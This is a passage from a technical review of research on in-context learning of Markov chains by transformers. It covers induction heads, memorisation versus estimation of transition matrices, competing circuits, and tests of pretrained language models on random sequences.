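The ideal predictor weights every lag by its posterior probability. The construction instead comes close to picking the single most likely lag, which is slightly worse on short sequences but equivalent on long ones. Both the construction and trained transformers matched this single-lag rule in experiments with a vocabulary of five tokens and sequences of length 128. With two possible lags, the trained models seemed closer to the ideal predictor than to the single-lag rule on short sequences. The researchers prove only for special cases, such as two lags, that the correct lag gets the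 highest expected total, and they rely on simulations for the rest.

A follow-up by Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*, removes the approximation for a related task. The prompt contains several short sequences with the same hidden dependencies, so the tenth token might always depend on the fourth. Again the transition matrix, π, is fixed. A first layer with one head per example gathers the tokens that occupied the same position in each example. The second layer then gives each candidate parent h′ of position h the score

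$$\text{score}_{h'}=\sum_{l}\log\pi\!\left(x^{(l)}_h\mid x^{(l)}_{h'}\right),$$

where l runs over the examples. The softmax exponentiates the sum, which turns it into a product of probabilities, and then divides by the total over all candidates. With equal prior odds, that is Bayes' rule, so the attention weights are the posterior probabilities of the candidates. In a model that Wei and colleagues trained on ten examples of ten tokens, the second layer's attention fell on the true parents, and the output weights approximated the transition matrix.

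## Training on a limited set of chains: memorising or estimating

In the last two tasks, all sequences shared one transition matrix, which the model could store in its weights. A related task uses many matrices. Before training, the researchers draw K transition matrices at random and fix them. For each training sequence, they pick one of the K and generate new tokens from it. The model almost never sees the same sequence twice, but it sees the same chains repeatedly. It can therefore either store the matrices and infer which one generated the current sequence, or use an induction head to estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence itself.

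In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) set up this task with ten states, sequences of 512 tokens and values of K from 4 to 2,048. They draw each row of every matrix from the flat Dirichlet distribution, as in the original task. Their two-layer transformer uses vectors of 64 numbers and trains for about 108,000 updates of 128 sequences each. To see what a model has learned, they test it on sequences from the K training chains and from newly drawn ones.

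### Four strategies

A model can use either token frequencies or transitions from the sequence, and it can use either one for estimation or retrieval, which gives four strategies. Unigram and bigram estimation are the predictors from the first section, and neither requires information about the training chains.

Retrieval first gives every stored chain a weight according to how well it explains the sequence. Let T⁽ᵐ⁾ be the transition matrix of chain m, π⁽ᵐ⁾ its long-run token shares and p_m the probability that the researchers pick it. After the tokens x₁ to x_t, the weights are

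$$\text{unigram: } w_m\propto p_m\prod_{s=1}^{t}\pi^{(m)}_{x_s},\qquad \text{bigram: } w_m\propto p_m\,\pi^{(m)}_{x_1}\prod_{s=2}^{t}T^{(m)}_{x_{s-1},x_s}.$$

The weights sum to 1 over the K chains. Both kinds of retrieval then average the stored rows for the current token:

$$P(\text{next}=j)=\sum_{m=1}^{K}w_m\,T^{(m)}_{x_t,j}.$$

Suppose there are only two stored chains, picked equally often. Chain A is the two-state chain from the first section, which stays in state 1 with probability 0.9 and moves from state 2 to either state with probability 0.5. Chain B is a fair coin. After the sequence 1 1 1 2 2 2 1 1, the four strategies give these probabilities for another 1:

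| Strategy | Calculation | Probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram estimation | five of eight tokens are 1s | 0.625 |
| Bigram estimation | (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) | 0.667 |
| Unigram retrieval | weight 0.32 on A, 0.68 on B | 0.629 |
| Bigram retrieval | weight 0.66 on A, 0.34 on B | 0.764 |

The token counts suggest the coin, because chain A would normally produce fewer 2s, but the transitions suggest chain A, because three of the four moves out of state 1 went back to 1.

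All four strategies are forms of Bayesian inference. The prior for retrieval is the set of K stored chains, and the prior for estimation is the Dirichlet distribution. Bigram retrieval is therefore the best possible predictor on the training chains, and bigram estimation is the best on new ones.

### Why retrieval wins on old chains and fails on new ones

Retrieval needs far fewer tokens than estimation because picking one chain out of 128 takes seven bits of information, whereas a ten-state matrix has 90 free numbers to estimate. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* compares the ideal predictors at K = 128. Bigram retrieval is close to its best loss after about 100 tokens and unigram retrieval after about 1,000, while bigram estimation matches bigram retrieval only after about 10,000. In a sequence of 250 tokens, each state appears about 25 times, and after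 25 observations of a row the smoothed estimate still has a loss about 0.12 above that of a predictor that knows the row.

On a new chain, the weights still concentrate on whichever stored chain fits best, even though none is correct. With ten states, this is worse than guessing uniformly. Using the row of an unrelated random chain gives a loss 0.90 above the minimum on average, compared with 0.37 for a uniform guess. Choosing the closest of the K chains gives only limited help. Park and colleagues found that as the number of states grows, a new matrix's distance from its nearest neighbour in the stored set increases much faster than its distance from the average of the distribution. Storing more chains barely changes this.

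More context can therefore make retrieval worse on new chains. After a few tokens, the weights are still spread over many chains, so the prediction is close to the average. After several hundred tokens, nearly all the weight is on one wrong matrix.

### Identifying the strategy

Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the strategies apart. The first shuffles the input tokens, which keeps their frequencies but destroys the transitions. This makes predictions much worse if the model relies on transitions, but hardly affects a unigram strategy. The second test draws another K matrices that the model never trained on, then gives the model a sequence from a chain in neither set. It computes the transition matrix implied by the model's predictions and measures the distance to the nearest matrix in each set. If the model retrieves a memorised matrix, the implied matrix should be closer to the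 training set. If it estimates the matrix from the sequence, neither set should be consistently closer.

The two scores, plotted against K and training time, divide the runs into four regions, one for each strategy. The model's KL divergence from each strategy is lowest in that strategy's region.

The researchers also fitted the model's predictions as a weighted average of the four strategies, using nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The fit is nearly exact inside the regions and slightly worse at their borders. As a control, they repeated the fit with four arbitrary predictors, such as one that always outputs state 0, and found no regions. When they fitted all eight predictors together, the arbitrary ones got almost no weight.

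The fitted weights also partly predict the model's error on new chains. Park and colleagues fitted them only on sequences from training chains, and the predicted error rose and fell with the actual error during training, although the model always did slightly better than predicted. They suggest this may be because the model relies more on retrieval when the sequence comes from a training chain.

### A threshold, and generalisation that fades

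Measured after 839 updates, a model's error on new chains falls slowly as the number of training chains, K, increases, then drops abruptly at about 64 chains. Beyond that, the model does almost equally well on training chains and new ones. Below the threshold, the model moves from unigram estimation to retrieval and never learns to estimate transitions. Above it, an induction head forms after about 600 updates, almost regardless of K.

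For intermediate values of K, models generalise to new chains only temporarily. With 128 chains, the error on training chains and new chains drops together when the induction head forms, but then the error on new chains rises while the error on training chains keeps falling. Researchers call this transient generalisation, and Aaditya Singh and colleagues (2023) had already reported a similar rise and fall in another in-context task. Judging by the fitted weights, it happens because bigram retrieval, which has a lower loss on the training chains, slowly replaces bigram estimation. Park and colleagues saw this for values of K between about 32 and 1,024. With 2,048 chains, the models were still estimating when training ended.

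The change is easy to see when a model has to continue the repeating pattern 0 1 2 0 1 2, which a random Dirichlet chain would almost never produce. During the bigram estimation phase, the model continued the pattern with 100% accuracy. After retrieval had taken over, it followed the most similar chain from its training set, and accuracy fell to a third.

When a model is trained on few chains, its error on new chains can rise and then fall as the input sequence gets longer. A model trained on 16 chains used bigram retrieval on short inputs, which made its predictions worse, and moved towards unigram estimation as the input grew. A model's strategy therefore depends on input length as well as training, so testing at only one length can mislead.

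### What moves the threshold

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with other architectures and data:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Vectors of 256 numbers instead of 64 | bigram estimation first appears at 1,024 chains, not 64 |
| Feedforward hidden layers 16 times the vector size, not 4 | it never appears at 64 chains |
| Feedforward hidden layers a quarter of the vector size | it already appears at 32 chains |
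| Learned position vectors instead of rotary encoding | it first appears at 256 chains |
| One or 16 attention heads | little change |
| Two states instead of ten | it almost never appears, even with 2,048 chains |
| Tokens that also encode the last transition | unigram retrieval disappears |

The first three rows suggest that a larger network memorises more easily, but the comparison of widths depends on what the researchers hold constant. They gave every model the same total compute, estimated as parameters times tokens. A model four times as wide has about 16 times as many parameters, so it got only about a sixteenth as many updates. When all models trained for 10,000 updates instead, the larger ones seemed to do better on new chains, as Louis Kirsch and colleagues had found in 2022. Park and colleagues attribute that earlier result to larger models learning faster per update.

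The researchers explain the two-state result by the ease with which the model can store such small matrices, but there is also a geometric explanation. A two-state chain has only two free probabilities, so it can be plotted as a point in a unit square. With 2,048 random chains, there is about one for every 0.022 by 0.022 patch of the square. Nearly every new chain therefore has a close neighbour in the training set, and learning to estimate would do little to improve the predictions of a model that retrieves stored chains.

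Changing the tokens so that each one records the last transition makes bigram counting easier, because the model no longer has to copy the previous token first. Bigram retrieval is then both simpler and better than unigram retrieval, so learning unigram retrieval first has no advantage.

### Encodings that prevent memorising

Changing how the states appear to the model can also prevent it from memorising. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, first mapped the threshold on a larger task, with 30 states, sequences of 1,000 tokens and between 1 and 10,000 chains. They used two-layer, one-head models with vectors of 8 to 512 numbers. They drew the transition matrices with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 rather than 1, so most of each row's probability falls on a few states.

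The experiments had three outcomes. With few chains, the models memorised, especially the larger ones. With many chains and vectors of up to 32 numbers, the models neither memorised nor estimated, and both training and test loss stayed high. With many chains and larger vectors, they switched suddenly to estimation and developed the attention pattern of an induction head. The failure with smaller vectors is plausible, since an induction head needs room for both a token and its predecessor, and 30 states already take up about 30 numbers.

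Lepage and colleagues then trained on a single chain but relabelled its states at random for every sequence. A memorised table is useless if the model doesn't know which state has which label. With 30 states there are 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³², possible labellings, far too many to store. The resulting models did about as well on new chains as models that had received a new matrix for every sequence. (The trick depends on the number of states. With three states, one chain has only six labellings, which a model could easily memorise.)

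All the training sequences have the same 30 rows in a different order, so a model could in principle still beat ordinary estimation on them by matching the rows it observes to the rows it has stored. The comparable results suggest that the models didn't come to depend on this, although the experiment tested only their predictions on new chains.

The other encoding gives the states new random, mutually orthogonal vectors in every sequence. The model scores possible next states by comparing its output with those vectors, so it isn't tied to a fixed list of states. It needed four layers, two heads and extra zeros added to each vector. Without the zeros, no induction heads formed, possibly because the model had no free space to store the previous token.

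After training on chains with 30 states, the model with random vectors handled chains with more than twice as many, and its loss was only slightly above that of the Bayesian estimator. A model with ordinary learned vectors has no vector for a 31st state, and it did worse when there were fewer than 30. The learned-vector model also predicted well only when the test chains were about as sparse as the training chains. The random-vector model was slightly worse on chains like those in its training set, but its error grew less as the chains became less sparse.

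### The retrieval circuit

Gibson, Cui and Reddy reproduced the four phases and used the edge-by-edge tracing method described earlier to find the circuit behind each one. In the bigram retrieval circuit, as in the induction head they traced, the first attention layer and the first feedforward layer encode each pair of neighbouring tokens as a vector, λ. But the second attention layer doesn't look for matches to the current token. It simply averages the pair vectors over the whole sequence. The second feedforward layer receives this average together with the current token and outputs the prediction:

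$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat\pi_n=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n).$$

Here s_i is the token at position i, and ψ is the function that the second feedforward layer computes. The researchers call φ a task vector because it represents which chain, or task, produced the sequence.

The pair vectors must be a nonlinear function of the two tokens. If λ were one vector for the first token plus another for the second, the average would depend only on how often each token occurs in each place. The sequences 1 1 2 2 1 and 1 2 1 2 1 both have four pairs, with two 1s and two 2s in the first places and the same in the second places. The sum would therefore give both sequences the same average, although the first has two pairs that repeat a token and the second has none. This is why the circuit needs a feedforward layer between the attention layers, while an induction head does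 not.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy tested whether φ determines which chain the model uses. They took a model trained on 128 chains and ran it on two batches of sequences, one from chain A and one from chain B.

1. Run the model on the first batch and save the output of its second attention layer.
2. Run it on the second batch, but replace that layer's output with the saved one.
3. Compare the predictions with those of an ideal predictor that identifies the chain from the first batch but takes the current token from the second.

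The patched model's predictions matched that predictor's, so it continued sequences from B according to A's matrix. The same swap worked in the unigram retrieval phase when applied to the output of the first attention layer.

They also trained simple linear decoders to read information from φ. Chain identity was easier to recover than it would be from a vector optimised to store transition counts, at least when K was small enough for the model's vector size. Transition counts were never easier to recover than they would be from a vector optimised to identify the chain. This suggests that φ stores the probabilities of the stored chains rather than the raw statistics.

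The transition matrices are probably stored in the second feedforward layer. Park and colleagues converted the output of each neuron in that layer into next-token probabilities and looked for the neuron closest to each of 100 matrix rows, taken either from training chains or from new ones. With four training chains, the average KL divergence between a row and its closest neuron was 0.09 for training rows and 0.17 for new ones. With 64 chains, the values were 0.11 and 0.13, and with 2,048 they were 0.17 and 0.18. With more training chains, each row was spread across more neurons, so this method would miss some of what a model has stored.

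Attention maps from one run with 64 chains show the circuit changing. At update 855, the second layer had the attention pattern of an induction head. By update 110,133, its attention was nearly uniform again, as expected from a layer that averages over all pairs.

### One model, two kinds of representation

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, study the same question with six-state chains and a six-layer transformer. They define a chain's task vector as the average internal vector on long sequences from that chain minus the average over all chains. On a sequence from the training chains, the vector at position t is approximately

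$$h_t\approx\mu_t+\sum_{m=1}^{K}\beta_{t,m}\,\theta_m+\nu_{s_t},$$

where μ_t is the overall average, θ_m the task vector of chain m and ν a vector for the current token. The coefficients β are never negative and sum to 1, and they approximate the posterior probabilities of the chains. As a sequence gets longer, the weighted sum moves towards the task vector of the true chain. This is the average over stored chains from the retrieval formula, written as a position in space.

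On new chains, the model can use context statistics that lie in directions nearly orthogonal to the task vectors. Yan and colleagues find that these directions appear only when the training set contains enough different chains. A single model can therefore have both representations, one for recognising chains from training and one for estimating new ones.

They also prove that a model that predicts new chains accurately must leave the space spanned by the task vectors if its predictions vary in many more directions than that space has. The theorem implies little about their own Markov task, because a row over six states has only five free numbers, and the task vectors for any set of more than a few chains can span at least that many directions. The evidence for the near right angles therefore comes from the experiments.

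### A race between circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy put the first threshold at about K = 94 chains for sequences of up to 256 tokens. In their explanation, two circuits develop in parallel while the model is on the unigram plateau, one for unigram retrieval and one for bigram estimation. The bigram circuit, an induction head, takes about the same time to form at any K because it doesn't depend on the particular chains. The retrieval circuit has to memorise the chains, which takes longer as K grows, so above some value of K the induction head forms first.

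The race has a clear winner because the circuits share one output. In the researchers' simplified picture, the model's prediction is a mixture,

$$\hat\pi\approx\vartheta\,\hat\pi_a+(1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b,$$

and training raises ϑ whenever circuit a gives the true next token a higher probability than circuit b does. The gradient that improves circuit a carries the factor ϑ, and the gradient for b carries 1 − ϑ. If ϑ reaches 0.9, circuit b's gradient carries a factor of only 0.1. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the losing circuit would have been the better predictor in the end.

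Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning*, had already proposed that learning speed explains such thresholds. Three pieces of evidence support this explanation in the Markov task. First, when Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained 64 models with different random seeds on 94 chains, each model either formed an induction head quickly or failed to form one within 50,000 updates.

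Second, slowing the formation of the induction head raises the threshold. They cut the gradient for the first layer's attention to the previous token to a tenth, without changing the model's computations, and allowed ten times as many updates. The threshold roughly doubled. Third, speeding up memorisation also raises the threshold. When they gave the second feedforward layer a learned vector that identified the true chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. Each change altered how fast its target circuit formed and barely affected the other.

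The race also helps explain several earlier results from Park and colleagues. Larger feedforward layers speed up memorising, so they raise the threshold. Learned position vectors also raise the threshold, probably because they slow down the induction head, which depends on finding the previous token.

### How many chains a model can store

Above the first threshold, a model forms an induction head but may still switch to retrieval later. Gibson, Cui and Reddy measured the time from the formation of the induction head until the training loss falls below the ideal loss for bigram estimation, which is impossible without memorising. Ignoring an offset in their fit, this time is proportional to (K₂ − K)⁻², where K is the number of chains and K₂ is about 7,000. It would therefore be four times as long for 4,000 chains as for 1,000, and infinite at 7,000.

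They also counted the chains on which a model beats bigram estimation. Above about 256 chains, models memorised only some of them, and the share fell steadily as K rose. Extending that trend to zero gives a limit of about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations. They acknowledge that the limit is hard to detect, since a loss still slowly falling might eventually drop below that of bigram estimation.

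To find out what sets the limit, they built a minimal version of the retrieval circuit. It gives a first feedforward network the neighbouring pairs directly, averages the results into a task vector, and passes that vector and the current token to a second feedforward network. The researchers then varied the length of the task vector and the depth of both networks:

- Adding a layer to the first network made almost no difference.
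- Removing a hidden layer from the second network cut the number of chains it could store about tenfold.
- Below 100 numbers, which is the number of entries in a ten-state matrix, lengthening the task vector raised the limit roughly exponentially.

So recognising a chain is easier than using that to produce the right row of probabilities. This fits the effect of feedforward size in the full models, though the minimal model isn't an exact copy of them, since its second network normally has two hidden layers and each feedforward layer in the transformer has one.

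The minimal model also shows that averaging pairs can support estimation. When K is very large and the task vector has at least about 100 numbers, the model's loss approaches that of the bigram predictor on both old and new chains, so the second network must be extracting the transition statistics from the average. A full transformer whose second layer could attend only uniformly, and so couldn't form an induction head, also went through all four phases once its vectors were about that long. Accurate prediction on new chains is therefore not enough to show that a model has an induction head.

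### Competing explanations of the threshold

The strategy a model adopts doesn't depend only on which one has the lowest ideal loss on the training data. As K grows, unigram retrieval gets worse, because token frequencies can't distinguish hundreds of chains, and it eventually falls behind bigram estimation. But over a broad range of K, ideal bigram retrieval has a lower loss than either, so a model that always chose the lowest loss would never estimate. Slowing down one circuit also moves the threshold without changing any of these ideal losses.

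Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, add complexity to the comparison. They treat a trained model as a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising predictor. The log odds of the memorising one after n updates are

$$\eta=\gamma\,n^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta C,$$

where ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's training loss is, and ΔC is how much more complex it is. They estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, so the memorising predictor pays for its list of chains. Three fitted constants, α, γ and an exponent inside ΔC, describe how training weighs the two.

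Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the model generalises. As n grows, the loss term catches up and the model starts to memorise, which accounts for transient generalisation. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

$$n^*=\left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With more chains, ΔC is larger, so the switch comes later. Because the exponent exceeds 1, the time before the switch grows faster than the ratio. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio would quadruple that time. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the feedforward layers, the fitted complexity penalty fell, which matches the higher thresholds of larger Markov models.

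Across many runs, the predicted weights correlate with the measured behaviour at 0.98 or higher. But none of the three tasks was a Markov chain. The closest one draws every token independently from one of K distributions, so the model needs only token counts, not an induction head. The researchers expect that extending the work to all four strategies would be straightforward, but they have not tried it.

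The missing induction head matters because its sudden formation makes the race so decisive. The formula gives every model with the same K and the same amount of training the same mixture, whereas the 64 runs with 94 chains split into two groups. The formula also has no term for the speed of a particular circuit, although one could refit its constants after slowing the induction head. The race explanation is better supported for the first threshold in Markov chains, because the researchers changed each speed directly and saw the threshold move.

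Both accounts predict transient generalisation, and for much the same reason: retrieval has the lower loss but takes longer to learn. They disagree about very large K. If storage capacity sets the limit, a model with more than 7,000 chains should keep estimating however long it trains. On the account of Wurgaft and colleagues, the model eventually switches to retrieval unless the two predictors become nearly identical, and for 256-token sequences ideal bigram retrieval keeps its advantage over estimation as K grows. Distinguishing the two accounts would take runs with well over 7,000 chains that continue far beyond the waiting times measured so far.

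## Pretrained language models given random Markov sequences

The models in the earlier sections were trained on Markov chains or similar artificial sequences. Large language models are trained on text, so they cannot have learned in training the transition matrix of a chain that a researcher has just drawn at random. If such a model beats the unigram predictor on a sequence from that chain, it must be using the transitions in the prompt.

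### Digits separated by commas

Park and colleagues mainly experimented on small transformers, but they also tested the 2024 Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They drew one ten-state transition matrix, generated 300 sequences from it, and wrote the states as comma-separated digits from 0 to 9. They restricted the models' outputs to digits and measured the KL divergence between the predicted next-digit probabilities and the true ones.

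With a prompt that did not mention Markov processes, the models' error was between those of the unigram and bigram predictors, and larger models did better. A second prompt stated that the sequence was Markovian, and a third added that the next state depends only on the last one. These additions clearly helped the 70-billion-parameter model. All the results come from a single transition matrix, so they don't show how much performance varies between chains.

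The commas may explain part of the gap to the bigram predictor. The model makes each prediction at a comma, so an induction head that matched only the current token would attend to whatever followed each earlier comma. That is every state except the first, so the head would return token frequencies. To act as a bigram predictor, it also has to match the state before the comma, which makes the researchers' order-1 chain an order-2 problem for the model.

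Take the ten-token sequence from the first section, 1 2 1 2 2 1 3 1 2 1, with commas added. Suppose that a position where the preceding state also matches gets w times the attention of one where only the comma matches:

| w | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

The first row is nearly the unigram prediction and the last is nearly the raw bigram prediction. A head with a moderate w would fall between them, as Llama 3.1 did. But a model's error can fall between those of two predictors even if its predictions are not a mixture of theirs, and Park and colleagues leave the question of which strategies Llama uses to future work.

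### How fast the error falls

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, tested several models from 2023 and 2024, mainly Mistral 7B, Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Gemma 2B. They wrote each state as a number and added commas where a model would otherwise have merged several states into one token. They measured error as the total variation distance, averaged over the sequence. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and never exceeds 1.

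They also prove a bound on this error. For a chain with d states and a sequence of N tokens, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R\;\le\;\inf_{\vartheta}\big\{\hat R(\vartheta)+K(\vartheta)\big\}+\bar B\,\sqrt{\frac{t_{\min}}{N}}\,\sqrt{\ln\frac{2}{\delta}},\qquad \bar B\ge 2\sqrt{\ln d}.$$

Here ϑ is a hypothetical model trained on Markov chains, R̂(ϑ) is its error on the sequence, and K(ϑ) is the average distance between its predictions and those of the real model. The constant t_min grows with the chain's mixing time, which is roughly how many steps it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the chain's current state.

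Zekri and colleagues infer from this a scaling law in which the error falls as 1/√N. The law follows only if the first term is small or shrinks at the same rate, and the theorem guarantees neither. The last term is large for short sequences. With three states and 95% confidence, it is at least 8/√N, which exceeds 1 for sequences shorter than about 65 tokens, so the bound is uninformative at those lengths.

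The measurements are useful even without the theorem. On random three-state chains, the errors of Mistral and Gemma fell at close to the predicted rate, while those of the Llama 2 models did not. Chains that mix slowly gave larger errors at first, but after about 20 tokens the error fell at the 1/√N rate, as does the error of an estimate made from counts. If a model copied the token that followed the most recent match, its error would stop falling. The curves of Mistral and Gemma therefore suggest that these models combine more of the earlier evidence as the sequence grows, but the slope can't show how they combine it.

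The number of states matters too. With random matrices of two to eight states, the error stayed flat at first and then fell at about the expected rate. The models had difficulty with more than nine states, and Park and colleagues used ten.

The exception is a chain with 700 states, where Gemma 2B beat ordinary counting. In the theory, counting errors grow as √d, where d is the number of states, and the bound grows only as √(ln d). Going from 3 to 700 states therefore multiplies the counting error by about 15 and the bound by 2.4. But the 700-state chain was a discretised Brownian motion, in which a particle drifts randomly and normally moves to a nearby position. Language models learn the order of numbers from text, while a counting table treats states 350 and 351 as unrelated. This could explain Gemma's advantage. On a nine-state chain that statisticians had designed to be hard to estimate,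 counting had a lower error than the language models.

### Hidden and nearly visible states

In a hidden Markov model, each state of a Markov chain emits a symbol at random, according to that state's probabilities, and the reader sees only the symbols. If each state always emits a symbol that no other state emits, the states are visible and the sequence is an ordinary Markov chain of order 1.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, gave Qwen and Llama models sequences generated by hidden Markov models. They used 234 settings with 2 to 64 states and symbols, and generated 4,096 sequences of 2,048 symbols for each setting. They compared the language models with the Viterbi algorithm, which uses the true probabilities to find the most likely sequence of hidden states and predicts from the last one. They call this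 the theoretical optimum, but the best predictor weights every possible current state by its probability. The two methods agree when the states are visible.

Dai and colleagues count a model as converged when its accuracy is within 2.5 percentage points of the reference and at least 95% of it. The models converged reliably when the chain was fairly predictable and mixed fast. Their full predicted distributions, not only their top choices, were close to the true ones. Seven models of different sizes did about equally well, except that the two smallest in each family did worse.

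The check on distributions matters because accuracy is a weak test on Markov chains. On the two-state chain from the first section, a predictor that always guesses state 1 is right 5/6 of the time. A predictor that knows the transition matrix is no more accurate, because after a 2 both guesses are equally likely to be right.

Two properties of the chain slowed convergence:

- **Entropy**, which measures how unpredictable the transitions and symbols are. With 16 states and a transition entropy of 3.5 bits, where the maximum is 4, Qwen2.5-7B still fell short of the reference after 2,048 symbols. The reference itself was barely better than guessing.
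- **Slow mixing**, measured by the transition matrix's second-largest eigenvalue λ₂. The effect of the starting state halves in one step when λ₂ is 0.5 and in 69 steps when λ₂ is 0.99. With 16 states and λ₂ at 0.95, a gap also remained at full length.

The number of states had no effect of its own. Chains with 4, 8 and 16 states gave nearly identical curves when their entropy was the same fraction of the maximum. This is compatible with the trouble that Zekri and colleagues saw beyond nine states, because random matrices become less predictable as they grow. Rows drawn from a flat prior have an average entropy of 76% of the maximum with three states and 84% with ten.

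### Habits learned from text

The model has also seen the symbols in a prompt during training, which can distort the result. Dai and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B by writing the same sequences with letters, digits or punctuation marks such as ! and #. The model eventually reached similar accuracy with all three. It got there slightly faster with letters when the transitions were unpredictable, but when they were predictable, letters led to much worse predictions early in the sequence. Dai and colleagues suspect that the cause is runs such as "AAAAA", which predictable chains often produce. Developers often filter repeated patterns out of training text, so the model may have seen few of them.

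Another such habit may be expecting random sequences to switch too often. People who make up coin tosses tend to alternate between heads and tails too much, and models learn from text that includes their sequences. A model with the same habit would underestimate the chance of staying in a state, mostly early on, before the evidence in the prompt outweighs the habit. The slow start on repeated letters fits this explanation as well as the filtering one. Benchmarks such as *UnpredictaBench* (2026) now measure randomness in model outputs separately.

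Restricting the output to the states means rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. If a model gives a probability of 0.3 to state 1, 0.2 to state 2 and 0.5 to all other tokens, the first two become 0.6 and 0.4. This makes the model comparable with a bigram predictor, which is given the list of states in advance. But it hides whether the model has inferred from the prompt that only two tokens are possible, and outputs aren't rescaled this way in ordinary use.

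### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer commercial models mostly produce text in response to instructions, so Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, asked models to continue a sequence. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Random Markov chains of order 1, 2, 4 and 8 generated the sequences from the letters A, B and C, and the prefixes were 256 to 2,048 letters long. One score measured how much better the continuation followed the chain than token frequencies would predict. Another compared the transition frequencies in the continuation with the true probabilities.

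At orders 1 to 4, the continuations usually beat token frequencies. At order 8, most models got much worse on both scores. Longer prefixes did not reliably help, nor did giving the model the complete transition rules. A counting baseline that used only the prefix stayed stable at high orders, so the prefix contained the necessary information. Since an order-8 chain over three letters has 6,561 contexts and the longest prefix has only 2,048 letters, the baseline presumably worked because the chains kept returning to a small share of those contexts.

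These results are hard to compare with next-token probabilities because each wrong letter in a continuation changes the context for the next one, so small errors can add up. Wang and colleagues separated single-step errors from this accumulation in a game of rock-paper-scissors in which some players followed a fixed rule, such as copying the opponent's last move. When the models had the correct history and had to predict only the next move, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in its reasoning mode was right 93% of the time and GPT-5 82.5%. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek model's ordinary chat mode were right 54% and 52.5% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Some models therefore mostly had trouble following the rule over a long continuation, while others often failed at a single step.

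In the same study, Wang and colleagues asked seven model configurations to name the players' strategies from a list, and accuracy tended to fall as the record grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds. A simple likelihood calculation identified every player's strategy correctly at every length. In the tests of Dai and colleagues, by contrast, next-symbol accuracy almost always rose with length. A model's explicit answer about a sequence is therefore poor evidence of what information its next-token predictions use. A reasoning model can also count transitions in its written working before it answers, so even a perfect continuation would not be evidence of an induction head.

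### Searching the activations for an algorithm

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, returned to hidden Markov models to find out which procedure language models follow. They gave 12 open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, sequences from 75 settings with four hidden states. This time they compared the models' predictions with the true optimum, which weights all possible states. The predictions generally approached it as the sequence grew.

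The researchers then compared the predictions with those of several known methods that have to learn from the sequence alone. No method matched the models in every setting, but three kinds came close:

- A linear window predictor adds up a separate contribution from each of the last few symbols, and fits the contributions to the sequence so far.
- A nonlinear window predictor has a separate set of probabilities for every combination of those symbols, like a higher-order n-gram table.
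- A spectral method estimates how often single symbols, pairs and triples occur, and uses these frequencies to update a running estimate of the hidden state.

The researchers ruled out the standard Baum–Welch method, which estimates the hidden model's probabilities explicitly. It did well on short sequences, where the language models had not yet learned much.

To see which of these quantities a model uses, they recorded the internal vectors of Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. They kept only the few directions in which the vectors varied most and trained a linear decoder to read each method's prediction from them. Decoding shows only that the information is present, so they then ran an intervention.

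1. Choose two sequences for which the method under test predicts different next symbols.
2. Run the model on the first sequence, and change its vector at the last position just enough for the decoder to read out the prediction that belongs to the second.
3. Check whether the model's own prediction moves to the second sequence's symbol.

The result depended on how clearly the symbols revealed the states. The first row of the table covers the case where each state has a typical symbol and emits the other three equally often.

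| | Nearly visible states | Mostly hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Share of symbols that match the state | about 93% | about 65% |
| λ₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Effect of changing the bigram prediction | almost as strong as changing the ideal one | almost none |
| Methods that track the model's accuracy | bigram, linear window and spectral | linear window, from about 64 symbols |

The bigram prediction was easy to decode in both cases, but the model's output depended on it only when the states were nearly visible. OLMo-2-1B, which predicted poorly, is an even clearer case. The researchers could decode the ideal estimate of the hidden state from its vectors, but replacing the whole vector did not change the output as expected.

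Across both cases, the window predictors had the strongest effect. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate the optimum with statistics over a limited window and do not track the hidden state step by step. This finding is compatible with an induction head that also attends to partial matches, because such a head combines evidence from several recent tokens in a similar way. But the researchers examined whole layers, not individual heads.

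The bigram result for nearly visible states is also weaker evidence of counting than it looks. Both sequences in each pair came from the same chain, and after a long prompt the bigram prediction for that chain depends almost entirely on the current symbol. The intervention may therefore have only replaced one symbol's identity with another's. A better test would take the two sequences from different chains and check whether the model continues one chain with the other's transition probabilities. Gibson, Cui and Reddy ran this test on their small retrieval models.

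### Removing induction heads

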